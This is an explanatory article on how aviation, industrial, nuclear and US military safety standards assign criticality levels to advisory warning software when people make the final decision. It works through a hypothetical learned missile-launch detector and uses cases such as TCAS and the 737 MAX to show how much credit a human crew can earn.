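# Criticality levels for advisory warning software when humans make the final decision

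## What criticality levels are and what an advisory detector does

A criticality level is a grade that engineers give to a function according to the harm its failure could cause. The grade determines how rigorously they must develop and check whatever performs the function. A passenger's reading light gets the lowest grade and requires very little paperwork, while the computer that moves an airliner's elevators gets the highest, and its makers spend years gathering evidence that they looked for their mistakes and removed them.

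Criticality levels exist because nobody can test complex software completely. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, explains that engineers used to find design mistakes through exhaustive tests and direct inspection. These methods still work for simple systems, but a complex system can enter more states than anyone could list or test. For complex systems, the FAA lets makers use "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Makers must do more of this work when the possible effects of a malfunction are worse.

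An advisory function informs or recommends and leaves the action to a person. Aviation and nuclear power both assign criticality levels to advisory functions, as they do to other functions. The FAA applies its safety-assessment rule to stall warnings, which alert pilots but do not fly the aircraft. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61226, *Nuclear power plants* (2020), likewise covers systems that give operating staff information or let them act manually. There is still disagreement about which level an advisory function should get.

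### How engineers assign a level

An analyst assessing a stall warning first lists the ways the function can be absent or wrong, called failure conditions in aviation, and the effects of each. The warning can stay silent as the wing nears a stall, or it can sound when no stall is near. These are separate failure conditions because they cause different harm. For each one, the analyst considers what would happen to the airplane and the people in it, allowing for the phase of flight, bad weather and any outside events that might coincide, and selects the worst effect that could credibly follow.

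The FAA has five severity grades for that effect, from none to catastrophic. The grade determines the highest probability per flight hour that the regulator will accept and the design assurance level (DAL), a letter from A to E that sets the rigour of development. The letters come from industry guidelines that the FAA recognises, chiefly SAE's ARP 4754 for whole systems and RTCA's DO-178 for software. The severity grades already take pilots into account. A minor condition requires only crew actions well within the crew's capabilities, while a hazardous one may load the crew so heavily that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely.

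Industrial plants use a different measure, the safety integrity level (SIL) of the standard IEC 61508. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without the safeguard and divide that by the frequency they can tolerate. The result, called the risk reduction factor, is how much the safeguard must reduce the frequency of harm. Suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without pressure relief, and the operator tolerates one burst in 5,000 years. The safeguard must then cut the frequency by a factor of 500, which falls in SIL 2 in the table in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers several ways to set a SIL, some numerical and some not, and the choice depends on the sector and the circumstances.

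The nuclear industry grades safety functions separately from the equipment that performs them. Under the IEC's scheme, engineers put each function into category A, B or C according to its importance for safety, and leave functions with no direct safety role uncategorised. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out one way of doing this in *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), and describes it as consistent with IEC 61226. The analyst plots the radiation dose that people could receive if nothing performed the function against how often the plant will need it, and reads the category off the chart. If there is doubt about a function close to a boundary, it goes into the more demanding category. Engineers then grade the equipment. The principal means of performing a Category A function goes into Class 1, and a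 backup may go one class lower.

| Scale | Level | What earns it | Probability that goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (DAL) | A | Catastrophic: multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| | B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less |
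| | C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or significant extra crew workload | About 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less |
| | D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | About 10⁻³ per flight hour or less, for reference only |
| | E | No safety effect | None |
| Industry (SIL) | 4 | Risk reduction factor of 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand |
| | 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
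| | 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| | 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Nuclear power (IEC 61226) | A | Principal role in nuclear safety | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ failures per demand (Class 1 equipment) |
| | B | Significant contribution | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (Class 2) |
| | C | Any other contribution | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (Class 3) |

The wording and probabilities in the nuclear rows come from ONR, and the probabilities apply to the equipment that is the principal means of performing the function. Class 1 covers the same numerical range as SIL 3 and SIL 4 together, but the standards are not interchangeable. The aviation figures are probabilities per hour, which suit a function that runs continuously, while the nuclear and SIL figures are probabilities per demand, which suit a function needed only in an emergency. IEC 61508 covers both cases. The SIL figures in the table are for functions needed no more than once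 a year, and for functions needed more often or continuously, the same four levels represent rates of dangerous failure per hour.

### Rigour, and three ways to be wrong

A criticality level sets how hard developers must work to find their errors. Level A does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours, because that rate applies to the failure condition. Under DO-178, for instance, a team at level C must show that its tests ran every statement in the code. A team at level A must also show that the tests exercised each condition that can by itself change a decision. Neither requirement yields a probability that the software is wrong.

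No one could directly measure a rate of one event per billion hours, which is about one in 114,000 years of continuous running. The FAA treats its figures as a supplement to engineering judgement, and holds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability.

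The probabilities in the definition of a SIL are targets to design towards rather than error rates, and IEC calls them "target failure measures". For computer-based nuclear systems, ONR prefers the term "safety integrity" to "reliability" because it wants to cover robustness, fault tolerance and freedom from systematic mistakes as well as hardware that keeps working. ONR adds that a bare failure rate depends on the environment as much as on the system.

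That remark matters a good deal for learned detectors, the kind of software at issue here. A learned detector gets its detection rule from examples through machine learning, rather than from a programmer. It can give a wrong answer for three different reasons, which can be illustrated with a detector that looks for missile launches in satellite images.

Hardware faults are the simplest kind of fault. For example, a memory chip fails, or the sensor's cooling fails and the image fills with noise. Engineers can estimate how quickly parts wear out, and a spare helps because two chips seldom fail in the same hour.

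A design error is a mistake that people built into the system. For example, a programmer might get a sign wrong in the code that converts image positions to map positions, so that the software plots launches in the wrong hemisphere. The error will recur whenever the same conditions arise, and a spare computer running the same code will repeat it. Reviews, testing and the rest of development assurance are meant to prevent or catch such errors.

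A detector can also make an ordinary misclassification, even when the hardware works and the code runs as specified. For example, sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble the exhaust plumes in the training examples, causing the detector to report a launch. The detector's boundary between plumes and everything else puts some things that are not plumes on the wrong side, and proofreading the code will not change that. More training data, a better sensor or a different boundary may make such errors rarer.

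The FAA's definitions don't clearly cover a detector's misclassifications. They define a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Misclassifying a glint fits neither definition well, unless the whole imperfect line the detector draws between classes counts as a design mistake. The IEC nuclear standard comes closer because it lists "performance", the effectiveness with which a function does its job, as a separate attribute of the function, and gives accuracy as an example. On that reading, a detector's misclassification rate is a performance figure that somebody has to specify. The function's category then determines how much assurance the developers must provide that the detector meets that figure.

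Suppose the specification calls for a detector that catches 95 launches in 100. A team could build it with the greatest rigour on any of these scales, and it would still miss one launch in 20, as specified. Or suppose the detector examines an image every ten seconds and raises a false alarm on only one image in a million. That is excellent by most standards, but the detector examines over three million images a year, so it will report about three launches a year that did not happen. If an analyst counted each false alarm as a failure under aviation's hourly targets, the failure rate would exceed even the target for a major failure condition by a factor of 36, and the target for a catastrophic condition by a factor of several hundred thousand.

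### The example detector

Software of roughly this kind is already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that US nuclear command, control and communications, a network of more than 200 components, already uses simpler forms of AI in areas including early-warning sensors. The memo gives no technical detail of these systems, so the example that follows is invented and deliberately simple.

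A satellite's infrared camera picks up the heat of rocket exhaust, and a learned detector analyses the images. When a bright spot looks enough like a launch, the detector displays the word "launch" on a crew's screen with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The crew assess the report against any other information they have and pass it to senior commanders, who weigh it again before it reaches a national leader. The detector does not issue orders or fire weapons. This is consistent with US policy. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

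A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that nine out of ten such reports are real only if somebody has checked that they are. The check would have to rely on test firings, space launches and simulations, and a surprise attack may look different from all of them.

The detector has two failures that matter. A false launch report is a report of a missile launch that did not happen, and a missed launch is a real launch that the detector does not report. The detector reports a bright spot when its score reaches a threshold. If engineers raise the threshold, the detector reports fewer glints but also fewer real launches that look faint or odd. Lowering it does the reverse. For a given detector and sensor, one failure gets rarer only as the other gets more common, so choosing the threshold partly means deciding which failure is worse.

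The natural measure for false launch reports is a rate per hour, because they can occur at any time, but for missed launches it is a probability per demand, because they can occur only when there is a launch. One detector would therefore need both kinds of target.

Civil standards do not govern nuclear warning systems, so any rating of this detector only illustrates how the civil schemes would work if someone borrowed them. If the detector triggered a retaliatory strike directly, with no human decision in between, the worst credible effect of a false launch report would be an accidental nuclear war. On aviation's scale that is catastrophic, and the illustrative level is DAL A, the highest available. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities", so the same category would cover both a small airplane crash and a nuclear war.

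The missed launch is harder to rate. Leaders lose minutes of warning, and in the worst case the missiles arrive before anyone has given an order or taken shelter, which would again be catastrophic. But radars might detect the missiles later in their flight, so an analyst who takes the radars into account could argue for a lower level than one who rates the detector alone. The level already depends on how much of the system beyond the detector the analyst considers.

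### Whether the crew changes the level

A false launch report can have its worst effect only if people believe it or fail to stop it. If the crew reliably catches it, the effect shrinks to a brief scare and some extra workload, which is perhaps major or perhaps only minor on aviation's scale. The illustrative level would then fall from A to C or D. In SIL terms, a crew that independently stopped nine in ten false reports would provide a risk reduction factor of 10, equivalent to one level. A crew that stopped 99 in 100 would provide two levels. A crew that passed on whatever the screen showed would provide no reduction, and the detector would need the same level as it would with no crew.

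Engineers routinely do this with machines. For example, ONR lets the integrity required of a computer-based system depend on the scale of the hazard and on whether other independent systems do the same job. It is hard to call the crew independent, because they see the detector's answer before they give their own.

Psychologists have names for two ways this can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to overlook what it fails to flag. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists it among the main hazards of AI in nuclear command, and warns that deference can turn the person making the decision into someone who only watches the machine make it. In the example, automation bias would lead the crew to accept a false launch report. It would also leave a missed launch undetected, since a crew that trusts the detector has little reason to look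 further when it reports nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated aid's advice when it is right. A crew that has had three false alarms this year may dismiss a fourth report that is real, and so miss a launch that the detector correctly reported.

None of the civil guidance above establishes whether, or by how much, the crew's decision lowers a missile-warning detector's level. The Federation of American Scientists memo does not assign a level either. It calls on the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration to write a standardised framework for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, with stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation. This suggests its author knew of no such framework in use, but a public document may still assign a level to a detector like this one. Any decisions the armed forces have made in classified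 documents are not available to check.

There are four main views on how to answer the question:

- Credit the crew and lower the level, on the ground that trained people with a clear indication and a manageable task will normally do it, as FAA allows for pilots.
- Credit the crew only as far as someone has shown, with evidence from realistic conditions, that they catch this detector's errors in the time they would have.
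- Give the crew no credit, and rate the detector as if its report led straight to the harm.
- Stop relying on levels for learned software, because rigour in development does not control the misclassifications that cause most of the worry.

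## Aviation's case for crediting the crew

The FAA lets manufacturers count on pilots to help keep an airliner safe. Its 1988 guidance listed crew procedures among the techniques of fail-safe design, alongside safety margins and designs that tolerate errors. The current version, the 2024 circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), keeps crew procedures on the list and explains what a manufacturer must show before relying on a pilot's response. It would be hard to find a better-developed argument for giving a missile detector a lower criticality level because a crew makes the final decision.

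### What a manufacturer has to show

Suppose a hydraulic pump fails in flight. A light comes on, and the pilots switch to a backup pump. If they did nothing, the controls would stiffen and the airplane might crash. The manufacturer wants to rate the failure by its effect when the pilots respond, which is a small increase in their workload, rather than as a crash.

The FAA accepts credit for the crew's response to a warning light if the manufacturer verifies that the sensor and its logic detect the failure and turn on the light every time, whatever the cause or phase of flight. The manufacturer must also verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to do the right thing in time.

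The FAA also requires that pilots be able to do the job without exceptional skill or strength, and without neglecting other tasks that safety depends on. The manufacturer has to consider what information the pilots have, how complicated the action is and how long they take to respond. Its claims about the crew must fit experience in service and human-factors evaluations. Flicking a switch would meet these requirements, but not a procedure that needed both pilots to pull hard on the controls for ten minutes while they worked through a checklist.

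Much of this checking relies on expert judgement. The FAA expects the manufacturer to consult engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists, and to consider what would happen if the crew performed the action incorrectly or not at all. In complex situations, the experts' judgement may need to be confirmed in a simulator or a flight test. After these checks, the analyst may treat the pilots' action as "satisfactorily accomplished", and the flight manual has to describe the action.

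The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, although analysts in some other industries do so. A pilot's response therefore either counts as done or gets no credit. If it gets no credit, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

There is a good argument for crediting the crew without estimating how often they err. Many failures on an airliner would lead to a crash if the pilots did nothing. An analyst who gave the pilots no credit would have to rate most of the affected functions catastrophic, and engineers could no longer use the levels to decide where to concentrate. The FAA's severity grades would also make little sense, since they depend partly on how much extra work a failure gives the crew. Barring numerical estimates of pilot error also prevents anyone from justifying a poor design by claiming that pilots miss the warning light only once in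 10,000 flights. The FAA judges that safety in service has remained acceptable under this mixture of fail-safe design, judgement and numerical targets.

When crew credit moves a failure from catastrophic to major, the permitted probability rises from about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to about 10⁻⁵. If the failure occurred that often, the pilots would have to mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times to keep the risk of a crash at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is a demanding standard for anyone. In practice a failure may be much rarer than its limit, which gives the pilots more room for error.

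The example detector leaves its crew much less room for error. It produces about three false launch reports a year, or one every 2,800 hours. To bring the risk of a catastrophe down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the crew and everyone above them could let through only one false report in 360,000. Treating a pilot as perfect may be a tolerable simplification when a pump fails once in a career, but treating a crew that way is harder to defend when they face a false launch report three times a year and the consequence of failure is a nuclear war.

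### When the indication is what failed

The FAA lets a manufacturer assume that the indication works when checking the crew's response. This is reasonable for the pump, because the light and the pump are separate and engineers can analyse the chance of both failing on one flight. But the missile detector is itself the indication, so a report of a launch that did not happen is a failure of the indication. An analyst who assumed that the indication worked would exclude the failure under study. The FAA's wording also supports this conclusion, because it makes an exception for the failures that the indication is there to announce.

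A crew can therefore be credited with catching a false launch report only if something other than the detector shows them that it is false. Besides lights and chimes, the FAA counts the airplane's own behaviour as information, such as the buffeting of a wing close to a stall. A pilot who hears a stall warning in smooth, fast, level flight has good reason to doubt it. A missile crew would need an equivalent, perhaps a second satellite viewing the same spot from another angle, or a radar that would pick up the missile if it existed. Looking at the original infrared image is a weaker check, since the glint that caused the false report may mislead the crew as well.

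When the detector misses a launch, the crew get no prompt. This resembles what aviation calls a latent failure, one that is not detected or announced when it happens. The FAA regards periodic crew checks as an undesirable way to find serious latent failures, and does not want manufacturers to use them where practical and reliable monitoring is available.

When a system monitors other equipment and alerts the crew to failures, the FAA treats the loss of the alert as a failure condition of its own, which analysts should rate major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If the equipment failure and the missing alert together would be catastrophic, the combination must be extremely improbable. Manufacturers must also assess alerts that sound for no reason, which the FAA calls nuisance alerts, but the FAA sets no default rating for them.

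That rule covers faults inside the airplane, but a missile comes from outside. The FAA's treatment of fire protection in the cargo hold is a closer match. A fire, like a missile, happens to the airplane, and the system has to detect it before anyone can act. If the airplane has only one such system, the FAA says that any single failure that disables it should meet the criteria for a major condition, so that the system is reliable enough and its developers take enough care.

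The rarity of cargo fires helps explain the classification of major, which looks lenient because an undetected fire in the hold could destroy an airliner. The FAA's accepted figure for a cargo fire is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one in 29 million hours. Even protection that failed in one fire out of 35 would bring the combined probability of a fire and failed protection down to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

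Nobody has a comparable figure for nuclear attacks. When the FAA's tables of accepted probabilities have no standard data for a condition, an applicant must justify any value below 1. An analyst who followed that practice for the missile detector would have to set the probability of an attack at 1 unless somebody could defend a lower figure. That would remove most of the relief that makes "major" acceptable for a cargo fire.

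### Levels for warnings that pilots may overrule

The FAA has already chosen levels for cockpit systems that warn pilots and leave the flying to them. One of these systems warns a crew who are about to fly a working airplane into the ground. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), a technical standard order, sets the minimum standard for this equipment. It classifies a false warning, misleading information and an unnoticed loss of the warnings as major failure conditions for Class A and Class B equipment, and as minor ones for Class C. A plain loss of the function is minor in every class. The software has to match these ratings, so a major rating requires at least level C.

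Flying into a mountain is catastrophic, so a missing terrain warning would be rated catastrophic if the warning were the only protection against it, but the FAA rates it two steps lower. The order doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the FAA gives credit to the crew. The pilots have charts, instruments and often a view out of the window, so the warning matters only if they also make a mistake.

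The FAA is stricter about collision-avoidance software. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold vertical speed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) leaves primary responsibility for avoiding collisions with the pilot and treats the system as only a supplement. The FAA still classifies an incorrect or missing advisory caused by the software as a hazardous failure condition and requires level B.

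Maggard (2023) explained in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation to equipment makers, that pilots who look out for other aircraft and controllers who keep aircraft apart both reduce the risk of collision. The FAA credited them by allowing higher failure probabilities than a hazardous condition normally permits. It did not let manufacturers lower the severity to minor or to no safety effect.

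Crediting the crew here lets the FAA accept a much higher failure rate. An advisory may go missing, with no sign that the system has failed, once in 100,000 hours en route and once in 10,000 hours near airports, which is 100 and 1,000 times the usual limit for a hazardous condition. The credit does not reduce the rigour required in development, so the developers must still write the software to level B.

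Some manufacturers credited the crew more than the FAA wanted. Maggard reported that applicants and some FAA certification offices had rated an unnoticed loss of TCAS as minor or as having no safety effect, and that the mistake persisted. He recalled a 2006 head-on collision over Brazil between a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet, which killed everyone aboard the 737. The Embraer's transponder and TCAS were not operating and its pilots had not noticed, so neither crew received an advisory.

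The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS-ETSO — Amendment 17* (2022) makes a similar distinction, rating misleading information from the same kind of equipment as hazardous and a loss of function as minor. Maggard warned about losses that nobody notices, because those can lead to a missing advisory.

| Warning system | False warning | Missing or misleading, with no sign of failure | Loss of function |
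|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, Class A and B (FAA) | Major, level C | Major, level C | Minor, level D |
| Terrain, Class C (FAA) | Minor, level D | Minor, level D | Minor, level D |
| Collision avoidance (FAA, with EASA for loss of function) | Major, level C | Hazardous, level B | Minor, level D |

The false-warning rating for collision avoidance comes from the FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II. The letters follow from the severity grades, except where the FAA states level B outright. ACAS Xa is interesting for another reason. Its makers replaced hand-written rules with a logic that they obtained by optimisation, which is a step towards learned software, and the FAA kept level B for it. (Europe's regulator has separate guidance for machine learning.)

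Predictive windshear systems, which warn of dangerous wind changes ahead, are even more like the missile detector. The FAA uses them in its circular to show that complicated software can fail in ways that are simple to list: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. The FAA doesn't rate the severity of these failures in that example, so it helps name the detector's failures but not rate them.

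Pilots are free to overrule a TCAS advisory, but they are a poor check on a false one. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that "immediate and correct crew response" to advisories is essential and that a crew that hesitates could lose the protection altogether. With at most 35 seconds left, pilots who stopped to question each advisory would make the system useless. They are a better check when an advisory is missing, because they can still look out of the window and listen to the controller.

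The missile crew's position is nearly the opposite of a pilot's. They may have some minutes to question a false report, but if the detector misses a threat, they can't look out of a window to see it for themselves. A false report is also far more dangerous for them than for a pilot, who will usually climb a few hundred feet unnecessarily and then descend.

### Whether the crew can count as a backup system

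SAE's guideline ARP 4754 offers another way to reduce a level. If a catastrophe could happen only when two independent parts of a design both go wrong, developers need not build both to level A. A supporter of crew credit might want to count the crew as one of those parts and so build the detector to a lower level.

The guideline, now in revision B, fits that idea poorly. Its levels apply to functions and to the hardware and software items that perform them. Developers can trade one part's level against another's because each part's development process can be graded. A pilot has training, a licence and a medical certificate, but no development assurance level, so the natural reading is that people cannot be members of such a group.

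The FAA's rules on independence would make it hard to count the crew as a separate safeguard against the detector's errors. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The FAA lists crew errors and sensors that supply data to more than one system among the common causes that can defeat several safeguards at once. The detector and its crew rely on the same satellite camera, and the crew see the detector's answer before making their own judgment, so it would be hard to show that they fail independently.

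Aviation analysts therefore credit the crew at the earlier step, when they decide how severe a failure's effects would be. The FAA calls the pilots' response an "alleviating factor" at this step, but says that manufacturers should not use it as a replacement for appropriate design, integrity and availability. It also warns against relying too much on crew actions, and notes that a single fail-safe technique is seldom adequate on its own.

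### The 737 MAX

The main objection to crediting the crew comes from two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor's reading was wrong, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

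MCAS moved the tail by itself rather than advising the pilots, but Boeing relied on the pilots' response when it rated the system's failure. Its analysts assumed that if MCAS moved the tail without cause, pilots would soon notice, pull against the movement and trim it out. If the movement continued, the analysts expected them to follow a memorised procedure and cut the power to the tail's motor. On that basis, they rated the failure major in normal flight.

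The FAA bans designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, but the ban does not cover major conditions. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, so its design could not have passed if Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would make it move. Besides setting off MCAS, the fault shook the control column to warn of a stall that was not happening and brought up alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

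A critic of crew credit would expect it to fail in this way. Somebody recorded the assumption that the pilots would cope, which lowered the severity rating, and the lower rating permitted a design that depended on the pilots coping. An all-or-nothing rule makes the problem worse because nobody has to state how often the pilots would fail, so nobody builds in a margin for those failures.

Defenders of crew credit can reply that Boeing's test was bad but the principle is still sound. The FAA asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise an indication. A simulator session that leaves out most of the alerts cannot verify this, because it is easier for the pilots than the real fault would be. On this view, Boeing took credit for the MAX pilots' response without the verification needed to justify it.

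Congress agreed that the assumptions should at least be stated. It passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, and the FAA cites Section 115 of that act as a reason for revising its circular. The section told the FAA to emphasise that manufacturers must clearly document certain technical details, the ways a system can fail and how long pilots take to respond to each failure. This should make it harder for a manufacturer to get a system approved on an unstated guess about pilots' reaction time.

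Several passages in the 2024 circular address the kind of reasoning that went wrong. An analyst who counts on the crew must also work out what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing. If the result would be severe, the situation may count as an unsafe operating condition, which brings in further rules on how to alert the crew. The FAA also notes that the number of simultaneous failure conditions can affect how well a crew performs, which is close to what the NTSB found.

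The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) also had its human-factors working group review the recommendations that the NTSB, the FAA and a House committee made after the accidents (GAMA, 2023). The group sorted its own recommendations into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, pilot response times and which pilots are representative enough to test. One result was GAMA (2024), which describes how to predict the errors a flight crew might make with a new design. GAMA offers it as an optional resource.

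The reply is only partly convincing. The FAA based the revision on recommendations that an advisory group made in 2010, years before the MAX accidents, so it was not simply a response to them. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the FAA's proposal for the accompanying rule changes, was broadly meant to standardise how manufacturers assess safety. Following the circular is voluntary. Specialists can still settle by judgement whether pilots will recognise a problem, and the FAA says only that complex situations "may need" a simulator or a flight test. Nobody has to estimate how often crews make mistakes. Regulators can now see in the paperwork what a manufacturer has assumed about the pilots, which is a real improvement, but the pilots may not behave as assumed.

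### Rating the example detector

The ratings that follow only illustrate what aviation's rules would give if someone applied them to the missile detector.

With no credit for the crew, a false launch report is catastrophic, and the illustrative level is A. To justify credit, the manufacturer would first look for an indication that the report is false. If the crew have only the detector's screen, they have no such indication, because the word "launch" and a confidence score of 0.9 look the same whether or not a missile exists. In that case the manufacturer can't justify credit, and the detector stays at level A.

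If the crew had a radar that would detect a real missile a few minutes later, they would have to recognise that an empty screen meant a false report, and not a broken radar or a missile that had yet to climb into view. They would also have to pass on that conclusion before a commander acted. None of this takes strength, and with good procedures it might not take exceptional skill.

The test should include everything that a launch report sets off. Showing one word on a quiet screen would repeat Boeing's mistake with the MAX. The crew should face ringing telephones, senior officers who want an answer, and other displays that repeat the detector's report and so appear to confirm it. The people tested should be ordinary members of the crews who will use the detector.

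If the crew pass, the analyst can follow aviation's logic and treat the false report as caught. Its effect is then a large extra workload and a loss of safety margin, which is classed as major, so the illustrative level for this failure becomes C. Crew credit cannot lower the level further. Nor would it make the detector's false alarm rate acceptable, because that rate exceeds even the limit for a major condition if each false alarm counts as a failure.

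Only other sensors can justify a lower level for a missed launch, because the crew cannot respond to an indication that never appears. Under the cargo fire rule, this failure would be at least major, which is level C. The missing collision advisory is a better precedent, because it also involves an advisory system that fails silently while other people and systems may still catch the danger. The FAA rates that failure hazardous. The illustrative level for a missed launch is therefore B, assuming radars would still give some warning. Without radars, it would be A.

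The same software can make both errors, so its developers have to work to the stricter of the two levels. Even if the crew get full credit for catching false reports, the detector stays at level B because it could miss a launch. Crew credit lowers the detector's level by one, and only if the crew have a separate source of evidence and someone has shown that they use it in time.

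## How US military software safety rates software that informs an operator

Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, engineers separately rate how much harm could follow and how much control the software has over whether that harm occurs. The operator's role mainly affects the second rating. In aviation, by contrast, analysts take the pilots into account when they rate how severe a failure would be.

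The standard covers hazards from the hardware and software of any defence system, and contractors must follow it when their contract requires it. The Pentagon could therefore apply it to a missile-warning satellite, where civil standards have no authority. The example detector below is hypothetical, so its ratings are only illustrations.

### How severity and control combine

The Department has four severity categories. A mishap, its term for an event that causes unintentional harm, is catastrophic if it could kill one person or cause losses of $10 million.

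For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of the mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense does not let them rely on those two alone for software. Developers usually write software for one application, so it lacks the long failure record needed to estimate a rate, which a pump used in thousands of vehicles might have. Engineers instead combine severity with a software control category, a number from 1 to 5 that reflects how much control the software has. The result is the software criticality index, the military's version of a criticality level, where 1 requires the most work.

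These are the combinations for a function whose failure could be catastrophic:

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone to detect an error and step in safely | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | The same |
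| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazard | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
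| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware that matters for safety nor provides information that does | 5 | None |

An index of 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and no catastrophic function can receive it.

The Department calls the required tasks the "level of rigor". A programme may leave some of them undone but must then record a default risk, which is high for index 1, serious for index 2 and medium for index 3. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but the standard does not require this for a medium risk.

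The armed services also have a guide to applying the standard, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). Engineers who follow it analyse failures function by function, much as in aviation, and assign an index to every software function that matters for safety. The services wrote the guide because they found it hard to get customers and developers to turn the standard's objectives into requirements. They warn that the safety programme will probably fall short if the contract's statement of work leaves out the safety tasks.

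### Three categories for one screen

Calling a display "advisory" doesn't settle its category, because categories 2, 3 and 4 can all include software that only informs people.

A display belongs in category 2 if it shows safety information "requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action" and a software fault or delay would allow the mishap to happen. For example, suppose a screen warns a technician that the pressure in a fuel tank is too high and that he must open a vent within a minute. If the screen freezes and he misses the warning, the tank will burst.

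A note to this definition seems to be misworded. It assumes that the time available to the operator "does not exceed" the time needed, which literally describes an operator with no time to spare. The drafters probably meant that the operator has enough time. The wording does not affect the index for a catastrophic hazard, because categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1.

Category 3 includes software whose information people use to make critical decisions, if the system has "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms" for each hazardous condition. The fuel tank's screen might qualify if the technician also had a mechanical gauge and the tank had relief valves that opened automatically. The Department requires similar redundancy when software issues a command that a person must complete, so asking someone to press "confirm" is not enough alone to qualify the software for category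 3.

Software in category 4 informs an operator's decisions but "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". An example would be software that charts last month's tank pressures to help the technician plan maintenance.

The definition of category 4 also requires the information to be "safety-related". The Department uses this term more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, applying it only to things whose worst consequence is marginal or negligible. It uses "safety-critical" where the worst consequence is critical or catastrophic. A 2017 tutorial from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) repeats the restriction in a note under the matrix.

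On a strict reading, then, no function whose failure could be catastrophic can be classed as influential. Yet the matrix gives that combination an index of 3. It may be meant for information that plays a small part in a decision with a catastrophic worst case, but the standard doesn't explain. A programme that wants the lower index can cite the matrix to justify it.

### Rating the example detector

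Before choosing a category, an analyst would have to decide whether the detector's errors can cause a mishap. An enemy who launches missiles intends the harm they cause, so one could argue that missing a launch is a mission failure, outside the scope of a standard about unintentional harm. A strike in response to a false launch report is also hard to classify, because a leader orders it deliberately but on a mistaken belief. The illustrative ratings here include both as catastrophic mishaps, because excluding them would leave the detector's two most important failures unrated.

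The first case is the false launch report. Suppose that when "launch" appears, the crew must work through a checklist and report within two minutes, and that any error they miss is passed up the chain as a real attack. The checklist is a predetermined action that they must start immediately, so on this reading the detector is in category 2. The crew's presence doesn't change its illustrative index, which is 1, the same as if the detector fired the missiles itself.

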